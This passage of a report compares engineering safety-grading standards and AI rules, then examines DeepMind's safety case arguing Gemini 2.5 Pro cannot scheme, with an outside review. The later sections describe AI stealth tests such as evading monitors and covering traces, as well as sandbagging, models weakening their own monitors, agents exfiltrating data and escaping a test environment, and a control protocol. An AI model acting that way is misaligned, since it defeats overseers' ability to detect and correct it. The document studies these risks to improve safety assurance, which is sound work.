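Several industries have engineering standards that set how much more evidence a worse failure calls for. These standards sort systems into grades and attach requirements to each grade, so that companies do not have to decide this again for every product. Most of them vary how thoroughly engineers must check their work, and only a few vary how detailed a model must be.

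### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions, which are specific actions that each prevent a specific accident. In an example from IEC (2022), a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers estimate how often the accident would happen without the function and divide that by how often society would tolerate it. The result is the risk reduction the function must provide, which determines its safety integrity level (SIL).

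| Level | Required risk reduction | Largest tolerable chance that the function fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose an accident that kills one person would happen about once in 10 years without protection. If society would tolerate it once in 800 years, the safety function has to reduce the risk by a factor of 80, which puts it in SIL 1. If the same accident would kill a hundred people, society might tolerate it only once in 80,000 years. The function would then have to reduce the risk by a factor of 8,000, which puts it in SIL 3.

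These numbers suit hardware that wears out, because engineers can measure how often a sensor or relay fails. They are less suited to mistakes in a specification or program, which are there from the start and may stay hidden for years. The IEC cites a British study that attributed 44% of 34 incidents involving control systems primarily to the specification. More than 60% of the failures were built in before the systems entered service.

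IEC 61508 therefore sets out working methods for each level as well as a numerical target. According to the software company itemis, a higher level calls for stricter methods of specification and verification, a design that tolerates more faults, and reviewers who are more independent. At the highest levels, the standard strongly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to specify a design and prove that it has certain properties.

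The car industry's version, ISO 26262, sets its levels by having engineers score each hazard for severity (how badly it could injure people), exposure (how often cars are in a situation where it matters) and controllability (how easily drivers could avoid harm). The levels don't depend on an estimate of how often software will fail. Only a hazard with the worst score on all three factors gets level D, the strictest. An example might be steering that suddenly locks at motorway speed. Each step down on any of the scores lowers the level by one, through C and B to A, and below that ordinary quality management is enough.

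The levels change how engineers test. At level A, the standard most strongly recommends tests that run every statement in the program. At level D, it most strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which requires many more test cases.

### Aviation software

DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aircraft, grades programs by the worst effect their failure could have. For each grade it lists objectives, such as showing that the software's requirements correctly reflect those of the whole system. The developer must meet some of these "with independence", meaning that someone outside the development team does the checking. The counts below come from Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015).

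| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: could prevent continued safe flight and landing | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

Level B has only two fewer objectives than level A, but the number that need independence is more than a third lower. The extra rigour for the most serious failures therefore consists mostly of having other people check the same things. The number of objectives falls sharply only at level D.

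Rushby considers how a standard should relax its demands when less is at stake. If an argument rests on ten independent claims, each 99% certain, confidence in its conclusion is about 90%. Letting one claim fall to 50% reduces that to about 46%, while letting all ten fall to 95% reduces it only to about 60%. He concludes that it may be better to accept slightly less certainty in every claim than much less in a few, though he grants that some claims may matter more than others.

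The example exaggerates the benefit, because the second version contains less doubt in total. If the same total doubt were spread evenly over the ten claims, confidence would be about 54%, which is still better than 46%. An even standard also prevents a developer from choosing to be lax about the claim that is hardest to support.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law uses a sliding scale instead of fixed grades. Companies must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 applied the duty to employers generally and requires them to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

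"Grossly" makes the rule stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a precaution would prevent one expected death, and officials value preventing a death at £2 million. Under cost-benefit analysis, the company would have to take the precaution only if it cost less than £2 million. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive suggested that the cost might have to be up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, and ten times for high risks to the public, before a company could refuse a precaution. In the example, the company would then have to spend up to £6 million to protect workers, or up to £20 million to protect the public from a high risk.

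In the loss-ratio rule, a disproportion factor multiplies the loss from a false negative. In the red-team example with a harm rate of 1 in 100, a factor of ten would raise the loss ratio from 100 to 1,000 and the number of clean trials required from 915 to 1,372. British law would therefore require noticeably more evidence than an analysis without the factor, but not an impossible amount.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to the use of complex models. Its example is an image classifier that looks for defects in X-ray pictures of welds. In a test on 246 pictures, the classifier passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. A human inspector costs £350 per picture, and a missed crack can lead to a leak or a rupture.

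They compared human inspection with full automation and with a hybrid, in which an inspector reviews any weld that the classifier marks as having one of the two more serious defects. If all the defects were cracks, the hybrid would be the better choice only where more than 87.2% of the welds were sound. With fewer sound welds, the cost of missed cracks would outweigh the savings on inspectors. The same classifier could therefore be acceptable on one building site but not on another, even if its accuracy didn't change.

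This comparison minimises expected cost and includes no disproportion factor, so it is more lenient than the legal principle it is named after. Giving extra weight to failures would raise the required share of sound welds. But Di Francesco and colleagues assumed that human inspectors never make mistakes, which puts the classifier at a disadvantage.

Fixed grades also have a weakness under ALARP. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that a company that only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk further. He accepts that quantifying software reliability is not always practical, but thinks companies should do it when they can, because the number helps to show whether more effort would be worthwhile.

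### Grading the model

ASME V&V 40, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 2018, comes closest to this report's question. It grades how credible a computer model used to assess medical devices needs to be. A team using it first states the question it has to answer and exactly how the model will help answer it. The team then rates how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, and the two ratings together give the "model risk".

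Suppose a company simulates how much a pump damages blood cells. If it also tests the pump in the laboratory and in patients, the simulation has little influence, and modest support for it may be enough. The simulation has much more influence if it replaces those tests. An error would have more serious consequences for a pump that keeps someone alive for weeks than for one used during a short operation.

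The team then considers a list of credibility factors, such as how carefully it has checked for numerical errors and how closely its validation experiments resemble real use. For each factor, it describes several degrees of rigour and picks one that suits the model risk. The standard does not specify which degree each level of risk requires, so two teams could choose differently, but each has to justify its choice.

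An AI developer could use this procedure without knowing any failure rates. A capability evaluation has great influence if the safety case rests only on the AI's inability to cause harm, and less if strong safeguards would also have to fail before anyone was harmed. The developer would need stronger evidence that the proxy tasks resemble real attacks when the case rests on inability alone. A higher grade would require better support for the evaluation, but not necessarily a more detailed risk model.

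The American nuclear industry grades the level of detail in its risk models. The 2009 edition of its standard for probabilistic risk assessment, which covers models built from event trees and fault trees, defined three "capability categories".

| Category | What the model can distinguish | Data | Effect of unrealistic assumptions on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The importance of whole systems, or of parallel sets of equipment within them | Mostly generic | Moderate |
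| II | The importance of significant individual components | Specific to the plant for significant contributors | Small |
| III | The importance of all individual components | Specific to the plant wherever available | Negligible |

The category depends on how the plant's owner wants to use the model, and parts of one model can be in different categories. An owner who wants to test certain valves less often needs a model that represents those valves individually. A coarser model may be enough to compare the importance of two cooling systems.

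The worst possible accident at the plant is the same in both cases, but the required detail differs because the decisions differ. So the nuclear standard supports the decision-reversal test more than it supports a general rule that greater severity calls for greater detail. The standard also treats realism and plant-specific data separately from detail, so an owner cannot reach a higher category just by adding components with guessed failure rates.

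Bankers learned a similar lesson from the 2008 financial crisis. Di Francesco and colleagues quote a Bank of England review which found that mathematical sophistication had given people false assurance that they could safely ignore other warning signs. British rules now require banks to list all their models, classify them by risk, and have people independent of the developers challenge them.

### The limit of testing

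The strictest engineering targets are far beyond what testing can show. Butler and Finelli demonstrated this in 1993 for systems such as flight controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the target is one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or about 10 billion hours, engineers testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would wait 114 years for the first failure. For the more familiar target of one failure in a billion hours, the times are a tenth as long, or about 114,000 years for one copy.

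Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these results and calculated that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. Finding the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years, because it would so rarely cause a failure.

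The obstacle is how much operation the target covers. A system that receives one input a day could be tested against the same target in about 16 months, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls process around ten inputs a second, so their tests could run little faster than real use.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. Suppose engineers know nothing about a program's failure rate except that it has run for T hours without failing. If they start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing as

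T / (T + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, or for any other period, has only an even chance of running that long again without one. To be 99% sure that it will survive 1,000 hours, the engineers would need 99,000 hours of failure-free testing, unless they had some other reason to expect high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini judged that combining tests with evidence about design and development helps, but still falls short of the most extreme targets.

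AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a program cheaply. A million copies would accumulate a billion hours of operation in about six weeks. But someone has to decide whether each output was harmful, and Butler and Finelli noted in 1993 that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The test requests would also have to be realistic, which for AI may be harder to achieve than the amount of testing.

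Standards do not yet fully reflect these results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software, although according to another part of the standard, such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. DO-178C avoids the contradiction by assigning no failure rate to software at any level.

### Whether a more rigorous process prevents failures

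Since testing cannot show that software meets the strictest targets, the top grades depend on the belief that careful development produces fewer dangerous faults. The best evidence for this is civil aviation's clean record on faults introduced during software development. Investigators have traced some incidents to faulty requirements, but Rushby points out that such errors are outside the scope of DO-178C.

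The aviation record shows that the whole system of training, design, certification and investigation works well, but not how much the software grades contribute. Measuring their contribution would require comparing similar programs developed to different levels. Such comparisons are hard to make because engineers assign levels by severity, so the programs treated most strictly differ from those treated leniently. Level A also requires the same expensive form of testing as the strictest level for cars, and early studies did not substantiate the benefits of that testing.

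Records from other industries have the same weakness. British boilers exploded 561 times between 1866 and 1875, killing 636 people. Between 1886 and 1895, after new safety laws, there were 317 explosions and 185 deaths, although boilers worked at higher pressures and there were probably more of them. Rushby also says that reportable accidents in Britain's offshore oil and gas industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the industry adopting safety cases. Better technology and greater attention to safety could explain much of both improvements. An assessment from the time attributed the fall in boiler explosions partly to drilling rivet holes instead of punching them.

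There is also evidence that a process can degenerate when people follow it without understanding it. DO-178A, the 1985 version of the aviation guidance, contained diagrams that some readers took too literally. Some companies refused to produce documents that the text did not list as "required". A later account concluded that people had not understood why the requirements existed. DO-178C still gives no explicit rationale for its methods, which makes it hard to tell whether they will work on a new kind of system.

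Rigour probably helps, because an independent reviewer or a careful test would catch many kinds of fault. But nobody has measured how much safer each additional grade makes a system, so a developer who moves a system up a grade cannot claim that its risk has fallen by a known factor.

### The EU Code of Practice and American state laws

Companies can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree that the degree of scrutiny, including the level of detail in their documentation, should be proportionate to the risk. It is one of the few rules on AI that explicitly connect detail with severity.

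The Code does not turn the principle into grades like those that set how many objectives aircraft software must meet, so an AI developer has to decide how much more scrutiny a tenfold greater risk deserves. The Code does require the developer to set criteria for acceptable risk and to add a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, evaluations that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off.

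These allowances match several omissions that have changed evaluation results, such as leaving out a better harness or more reasoning effort. But the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, and it allows developers to express risk as a label such as "moderate" or "critical". If the limit is 0.5 extra attacks a year, a developer might set a clear margin by releasing only below 0.25. A margin on a label is much harder to check, because nobody can say how far "moderate" is from "critical".

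The Code requires more justification. A developer must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions resemble a list of defeaters, and they give regulators specific things to watch for after release.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to large developers of frontier models. It defines catastrophic risk by severity, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess such risks, what thresholds they use and how they decide whether safeguards are adequate. The law doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe or a level of confidence that developers must reach. Its main requirement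 for evidence is that developers not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. "Unreasonable risk" is vague, but courts could have made it more precise over time, as British courts did with "reasonably practicable". Amendments agreed with the governor moved the law much closer to California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

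Both states use severity to decide which risks the law covers, but neither requires stronger evidence for an error that could kill 50,000 people than for one that could kill 50. Each developer has to decide in its own framework whether to require it, so the standard can differ between developers.

### Proportional rigour for frontier AI

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York argue that AI developers should adopt the older industries' approach of risk proportionality, which they describe as a long-established norm of safety assurance. They expect the argument and evidence to be more detailed when a system and its setting are more critical, novel and uncertain. Frontier AI is very novel and uncertain, so on this view it needs unusually detailed safety cases even before anyone considers how severe the harm could be.

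Habli and colleagues also want the safety case to cover the whole system in which an AI model operates. A model cannot cause a biological attack without a person who has hostile intentions and the resources to act on its advice. They propose linked arguments about the model, the engineered system around it, and ethical trade-offs, such as those between safety and privacy. The safety case would then include some of the factors that evaluations of the model alone leave out.

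Feakins, Habli and colleagues compare safety integrity levels with the capability levels that AI companies already use to trigger safeguards, and they want industry standards for each hazard. They also want evidence from the whole life of a system, including choices made before training, and argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they happened to survive their tests. They reject the idea that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weaker systems, since a more capable and opaque system seems to need a more careful organisation.

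The comparison with integrity levels is only partly apt. A SIL starts from a tolerable risk and specifies how much a safety function must reduce the danger, whereas the companies' levels start from what a model can do and usually include no required reduction. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported reducing the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Taken at face value, a reduction of more than ten times would just reach the lowest integrity level. But engineers can assume that a valve works the same way in tests and in use, and that assumption might not hold for a scheming system.

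Feakins and colleagues also recommend ALARP, partly as a way to handle harms so severe that they seem infinite. ALARP does not solve that problem, because it too needs a finite value for the harm. No precaution against an infinite loss is ever grossly disproportionate, so the developer could never stop adding more.

The main reply to the York group is that proportional rigour depends on knowledge that AI developers lack. Ziosi and colleagues point out that historical data are sparse or absent for rare and severe harms. A single AI risk may also involve many interacting scenarios, with no dominant one to model. They warn that safety cases become less valuable when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model, and that relying on safety cases could create a false sense of safety. Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, and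 they mention long-standing reservations about integrity levels.

The reply is strongest against methods that need numbers, because nobody can calculate a required risk reduction, or show that a precaution would cost ten times its benefit, without some estimate of how often harm would occur. It is weaker against grading in general. DO-178C and ISO 26262 assign software to levels without estimating how often the software will fail, and V&V 40 requires only a judgement of how much a decision depends on a model and how bad a mistake would be. AI developers can often judge both roughly, even when they cannot estimate the probability of an attack.

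Regulators would find it hard to decide what each grade should require of AI developers. The objectives in DO-178C grew out of decades of experience with aircraft software, while AI developers have few methods proven to prevent serious harm. A regulator that set 71 objectives for the most dangerous AI systems might not know whether meeting them made the systems safer. The value of safety cases is also uncertain. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

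Some requirements, such as independent checking, do not depend on that experience. Independent checking guards against wishful thinking and commercial pressure whatever method a developer uses, and the aviation grades require the most of it where failures are worst. A first set of grades for AI could therefore specify who must repeat an evaluation, how much access they must have and who must approve the result. Later versions could add requirements for particular tests as evidence accumulates on which ones work.

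## DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong and colleagues. The case deals with scheming rather than misuse, so the dangerous actor in its risk model is the AI system itself, working inside the company that built it. Eleven months later, outside reviewers Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in which they describe the argument and its tests and ask whether they would justify deploying the system.

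### The argument, premise by premise

The case assumes that the system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. It then argues that the system could do no serious damage anyway:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned system needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

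Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. DeepMind defines situational awareness as knowing facts about AI models and how companies deploy and oversee them, using those facts to achieve something, and seeking out more.

DeepMind supports the claim about stealth by comparing AI systems with employees. It argues that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company. If a company supervises its AI systems at least as closely, and if those systems resemble people in the ways that matter, a system would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to do the same. For the claim about awareness, DeepMind cites expert consensus, which the reviewers traced to two papers. One supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. The other also describes failures that require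 no awareness, such as a system exploiting faults in the way its developers reward it.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If both abilities are necessary, lacking either one is enough for the conclusion to hold, so DeepMind has to be right about only one of them. But this is a two-legged argument in which both legs depend on the first premise. If there is a 20% chance that the premise is false, the argument has at least a 20% chance of being unsound, however good the tests of the model are.

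Barrett and colleagues think the premise is false as stated. A system with great stealth but no awareness could still do severe harm if its instructions contained the information it needed, and one with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. They recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities. This claim is much harder to support, because a mistake about either ability would defeat it.

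### The sixteen tests

DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The model solved two of each, according to the company's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

The reviewers did not think the stealth tests equally informative.

| What the system had to do | What the result is worth, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|
| Cover up the traces of an unauthorised action | Good evidence, because it combines several covert skills |
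| Get prohibited content past an automated monitor | Good evidence, because it tests evasion directly |
| Break rules as part of a long strategy | Limited, because poor planning would also explain a failure |
| Find a pattern in the oversight | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim |
| Sway a person's decision unnoticed | Weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, and more a test of persuasion |

In the last of these tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. DeepMind claimed that the model did worse than people on the stealth tests, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that it did better than people on two of the five. DeepMind warned readers to take the human scores "with a pinch of salt" because they came from only a few people.

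Barrett and colleagues count only about three distinct tests among the eleven awareness tests. In nine of them, the system had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Barrett and colleagues add that a system might fail all eleven because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, even if it understands its situation well. Each test took place in a single session, so none could detect awareness that builds up as a system stores notes between jobs.

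Even if the eleven tests were independent and randomly sampled from all the situations that call for awareness, they would be too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. A score of two out of eleven would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 5% to about 48%. For stealth, two out of five would be compatible with a rate from about 12% to about 77%.

The reviewers weighed the results using the same kind of comparison that the loss-ratio rule takes from Bayes' theorem, but gave no numbers, because these would have been subjective and the tests overlapped. They concluded that the results moderately support the narrow claims that the model did not reliably show these abilities in these tests. They found only weak support for the claims the safety case needs, that the model lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use. The two reviewers who did this work found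 the exercise valuable but its output "not directly useful".

Sandbagging is a particular problem for tests of awareness, because a system needs some awareness to recognise a test and fail it on purpose. DeepMind listed sandbagging among its own defeaters but, according to the review, took no measures against it and gave no argument for ruling it out.

### Where the system ends

DeepMind treated the system as a model that receives and returns text, with human overseers outside it. Barrett and colleagues found no fuller description, so they drew up their own, with eleven components: the model, the people who set tasks, the people who review them, the agent software, the instructions and background material the model receives, its memory, access rules, a gateway to tools, safety monitors, logs, and a procedure for responding to incidents.

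The reviewers note that DeepMind's tests mainly cover one of the eleven, the language model. Elsewhere they say DeepMind tested only the model, which is slightly too strong because the awareness tests ran it as an agent on a Linux computer.

The omission matters because the surrounding components can supply what the model lacks. A system with access to internal documents can look up how the company monitors it instead of having to work it out. Agent software that splits a job into fifty harmless-looking steps can produce a harmful result without any single step that a monitor would flag. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, DeepMind tested for the abilities under one narrow set of background conditions, and Google's own staff would probably create others in their ordinary work.

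An inability argument is supposed to hold even if someone removes every safeguard, yet DeepMind's first premise depends on human oversight. The system needs top human-level stealth only because people are watching it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* therefore suggests that the case is really a control argument. If so, DeepMind had to show that its overseers are effective, but the reviewers found no description of who checks the system's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut it down.

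The comparison with employees also idealises the system in ways that mostly understate the danger. An AI system can work faster than a person, produce more than anyone can read, and run as many copies that share the same flaw. DeepMind itself listed several of these differences. The reviewers add that AI systems may help write the code that monitors them, so a misaligned system could attack its own oversight.

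The safety case covers "internal deployment", which might mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. An error in an update to Android could do far more harm than one in a research team's private experiments, so tests that are adequate for the experiments might not be adequate for the update.

DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The technical report explains that alert thresholds are set low enough that a model below one is unlikely to reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. The reviewers object that developers spend the time between tests trying to make their models better at planning, understanding people and working independently, all of which help with stealth or awareness. A fixed period also doesn't adjust for what happens during it. The allowance for improvement in the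 sketch by Buhl and colleagues handles this better because it can run out at any time.

### Stakes that nobody had set

Six people carried out the review, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. To counter confirmation bias, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

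The reviewers found no definition of "severe harm". In a separate paper from April 2025, DeepMind had described such harms as incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that because society has not agreed on a threshold, DeepMind has to say what scale of harm its case covers. For their review, they defined severe harm as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills at least 100 people or injures thousands.

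DeepMind had also published no criticality analysis, so the reviewers did their own, using the car industry's three factors for grading hazards. They rated the severity of the possible harm as high and the exposure to it as substantial. They were uncertain whether anyone could control the harm once it began, since scheming is covert by definition. They say this combination would call for the strictest level of assurance in an established industry.

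DeepMind did not specify a harm or a limit on its probability, so nobody can work out how much evidence would have been enough. Sixteen tests might be ample if a mistake would only waste a few days' work. They are far too few to demonstrate a failure rate of about one in a billion, which the reviewers mention as typical for systems capable of severe harm. Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate a rate that low. That target may be wrong for an AI system used inside one company, but DeepMind proposed no other.

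The reviewers also listed ways an internal system might cause severe harm, to see whether each required stealth and awareness. In one, a researcher tests an agent in an environment with powerful credentials and an open internet connection, and the agent copies sensitive material to the outside. In another, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of a cloud service, a colleague approves the change, and the service fails under ordinary load. In a third, a model slightly weakens the tests or monitors it helps to build, and a more capable successor exploits the gap months later.

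These scenarios came from brainstorming, and the reviewers used their own judgement to rate their plausibility as "low" or "moderate". The scenarios are of little use as estimates of risk, but they are more useful as objections to the first premise, because one credible route that needs no stealth is enough to show that stealth is not always necessary. Real incidents have not yet settled whether it is. A faulty boundary played a part when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cites the incident as one in which the agents showed both stealth and situational awareness.

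### Whether accidents refute a premise about sabotage

The argument from employees rests partly on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offer two main counter-examples, in which nobody involved was hiding anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

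The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the damage from the CrowdStrike outage was well above it. The claim that supervised people cannot cause severe harm is therefore false if taken literally.

DeepMind could reply that it meant only that supervision would stop a person who was trying to do severe harm, unless that person was extremely stealthy. An accident doesn't directly refute this narrower claim, because nobody was trying to do harm, but it does weaken it. A reviewer sees the change to a program but not the motive behind it. If an honest mistake can get through and do billions of dollars of damage, an identical change made on purpose could get through too. The saboteur also wouldn't have to stay hidden afterwards, because the damage can happen quickly. Knight Capital's losses took 45 minutes, and identifying the cause after that could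 not reverse them.

The accidents don't show how easily a saboteur could find such a change. Companies make huge numbers of software changes, and hardly any end in disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that one deliberately faulty change in 10,000 passes review and causes severe harm. An employee who slips in 20 such changes has about a 0.2% chance of success, so oversight of employees looks excellent. An AI system that submits 20,000 has about an 86% chance, provided the attempts are independent and the failures look like ordinary bugs. Oversight could therefore have worked well against people for decades and still fail against an AI system that is no stealthier than they are. DeepMind's list of defeaters includes the possibility that AI agents may have more opportunities than people to cause harm and so need less stealth.

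The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros on unauthorised bets that one of its traders had concealed. This was intentional deception by a supervised employee, and it was costly enough to count. Someone defending the premise could say the trader must have had top human-level stealth, since he succeeded. But DeepMind does not define that level precisely, and if success proves it, no example could count against the premise.

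The text of DeepMind's paper mostly concerns severe harm through scheming, but the main claim in its diagram covers any severe harm from a misaligned system. The reviewers understood the broader wording to be intentional, on the grounds that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the system was scheming. The accidents are direct evidence against the broader claim, because oversight has to catch mistakes as well as scheming.

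### A research paper or the basis for a decision

The reviewers judge the safety case by the standard for a real deployment decision, though they acknowledge that it is unclear whether DeepMind ever used it for one. The official description of the model cites the safety case, and the technical report lists the stealth and awareness results before concluding that Gemini 2.5 Pro is "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". But the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, calls its danger levels for misalignment exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and sets no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels.

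If the case was research, it is unfair to fault it for lacking a register of hazards or a numerical risk target. The objections to its logic and tests apply either way. The technical report also gave readers little reason to think the results were merely illustrative.

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its tests as well as its argument, which made such a detailed review possible. The reviewers call the case unusually explicit about its structure and its dependence on evaluations. They list 20 logical objections, or defeaters, and say DeepMind had already written down ten of them. Naming a defeater helps readers see where an argument might fail, but doesn't make the failure less likely. DeepMind said the case would hold for the near future despite these ten, without estimating how much doubt they left or explaining why that doubt was acceptable.

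The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to DeepMind. They also note some weaknesses they did not follow up. For example, the case treats scheming as something a system either can or cannot do, although a system might manage it occasionally. The case also covers only whether the model can scheme, not whether it tends to.

### An attempt to reuse the case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and others, tested DeepMind's safety case in a trial on a fictional robotics company. The team hoped to use DeepMind's argument as a ready-made part of its own case for letting Gemini 2.5 write code for robots that work beside people.

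This failed because of DeepMind's modelling choices. A customer gets the model without DeepMind's overseers, so a conclusion that depends on them does not apply to the customer. The customer also cares about much smaller harms. The robotics company counted any death, or a loss above $10 million, as unacceptable. That financial threshold is a hundred times lower than the one the reviewers had assumed for DeepMind.

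The team examined four idealisations from the case to see whether they were "true enough" for the decision:

- that stealth in people is a fair stand-in for stealth in AI systems;
- that oversight works as well on AI systems as it does on people;
- that situational awareness consists of just the three parts DeepMind named;
- that a system without stealth and awareness has no other means of causing unacceptable harm.

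None passed. The team withdrew the assumption about oversight because no measurement could show it to be wrong, and the team held that an argument that cannot fail does not help the safety case.

Instead, the team described an attacker that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read all the code and the rules for checking it, and can spread an attack over any number of separate changes, but cannot alter the checking tools. The company would plant such attacks and measure the proportion its checks catch, with limits built into the robots' hardware as a backstop. After any change to the model, its software or its permissions, the model could not add code until the company had repeated the tests.

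This replaces an unmeasured ability with a conservative assumption. The company now needs to know how well its checks perform against something very capable, not how stealthy Gemini is. That is a better basis for a safety case because the company can measure it, although nobody has done so yet. In the exercise, the team specified the tests but did not run them, and it set a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of unacceptable harm without deriving that figure from anything. It ended by changing the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls.

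### DeepMind's approach since then

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the September edition of its framework extended the policy to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the treatment of misalignment as exploratory.

The next version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) went further. It came out on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review, so it is not a response to the published version of the review. It makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level", a new category for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches one of the critical levels. This partly meets the complaint that the 2025 case ignored harms that were less than severe. The framework also says that evaluators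 should try to give models suitable software and computing power, so that the tests reflect the systems people are likely to build.

The reasoning behind the 2025 case has meanwhile become a general rule. Google DeepMind sets its critical levels by identifying the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and then the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. A model that reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level counts as an acceptable risk, because it should lack the necessary abilities. The reviewers' main objection also applies to this rule. A model could pass every test and still be dangerous if there is a route to harm that nobody foresaw, or if the model's surroundings supply one of the necessary abilities.

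A model that reaches the tracked level for misalignment needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, at least before external release or high-risk internal use. The framework requires a supplementary safety case only at the critical levels. Worrying stealth and awareness would therefore not be enough to require the kind of safety case that DeepMind wrote in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it believed lacked those capabilities.

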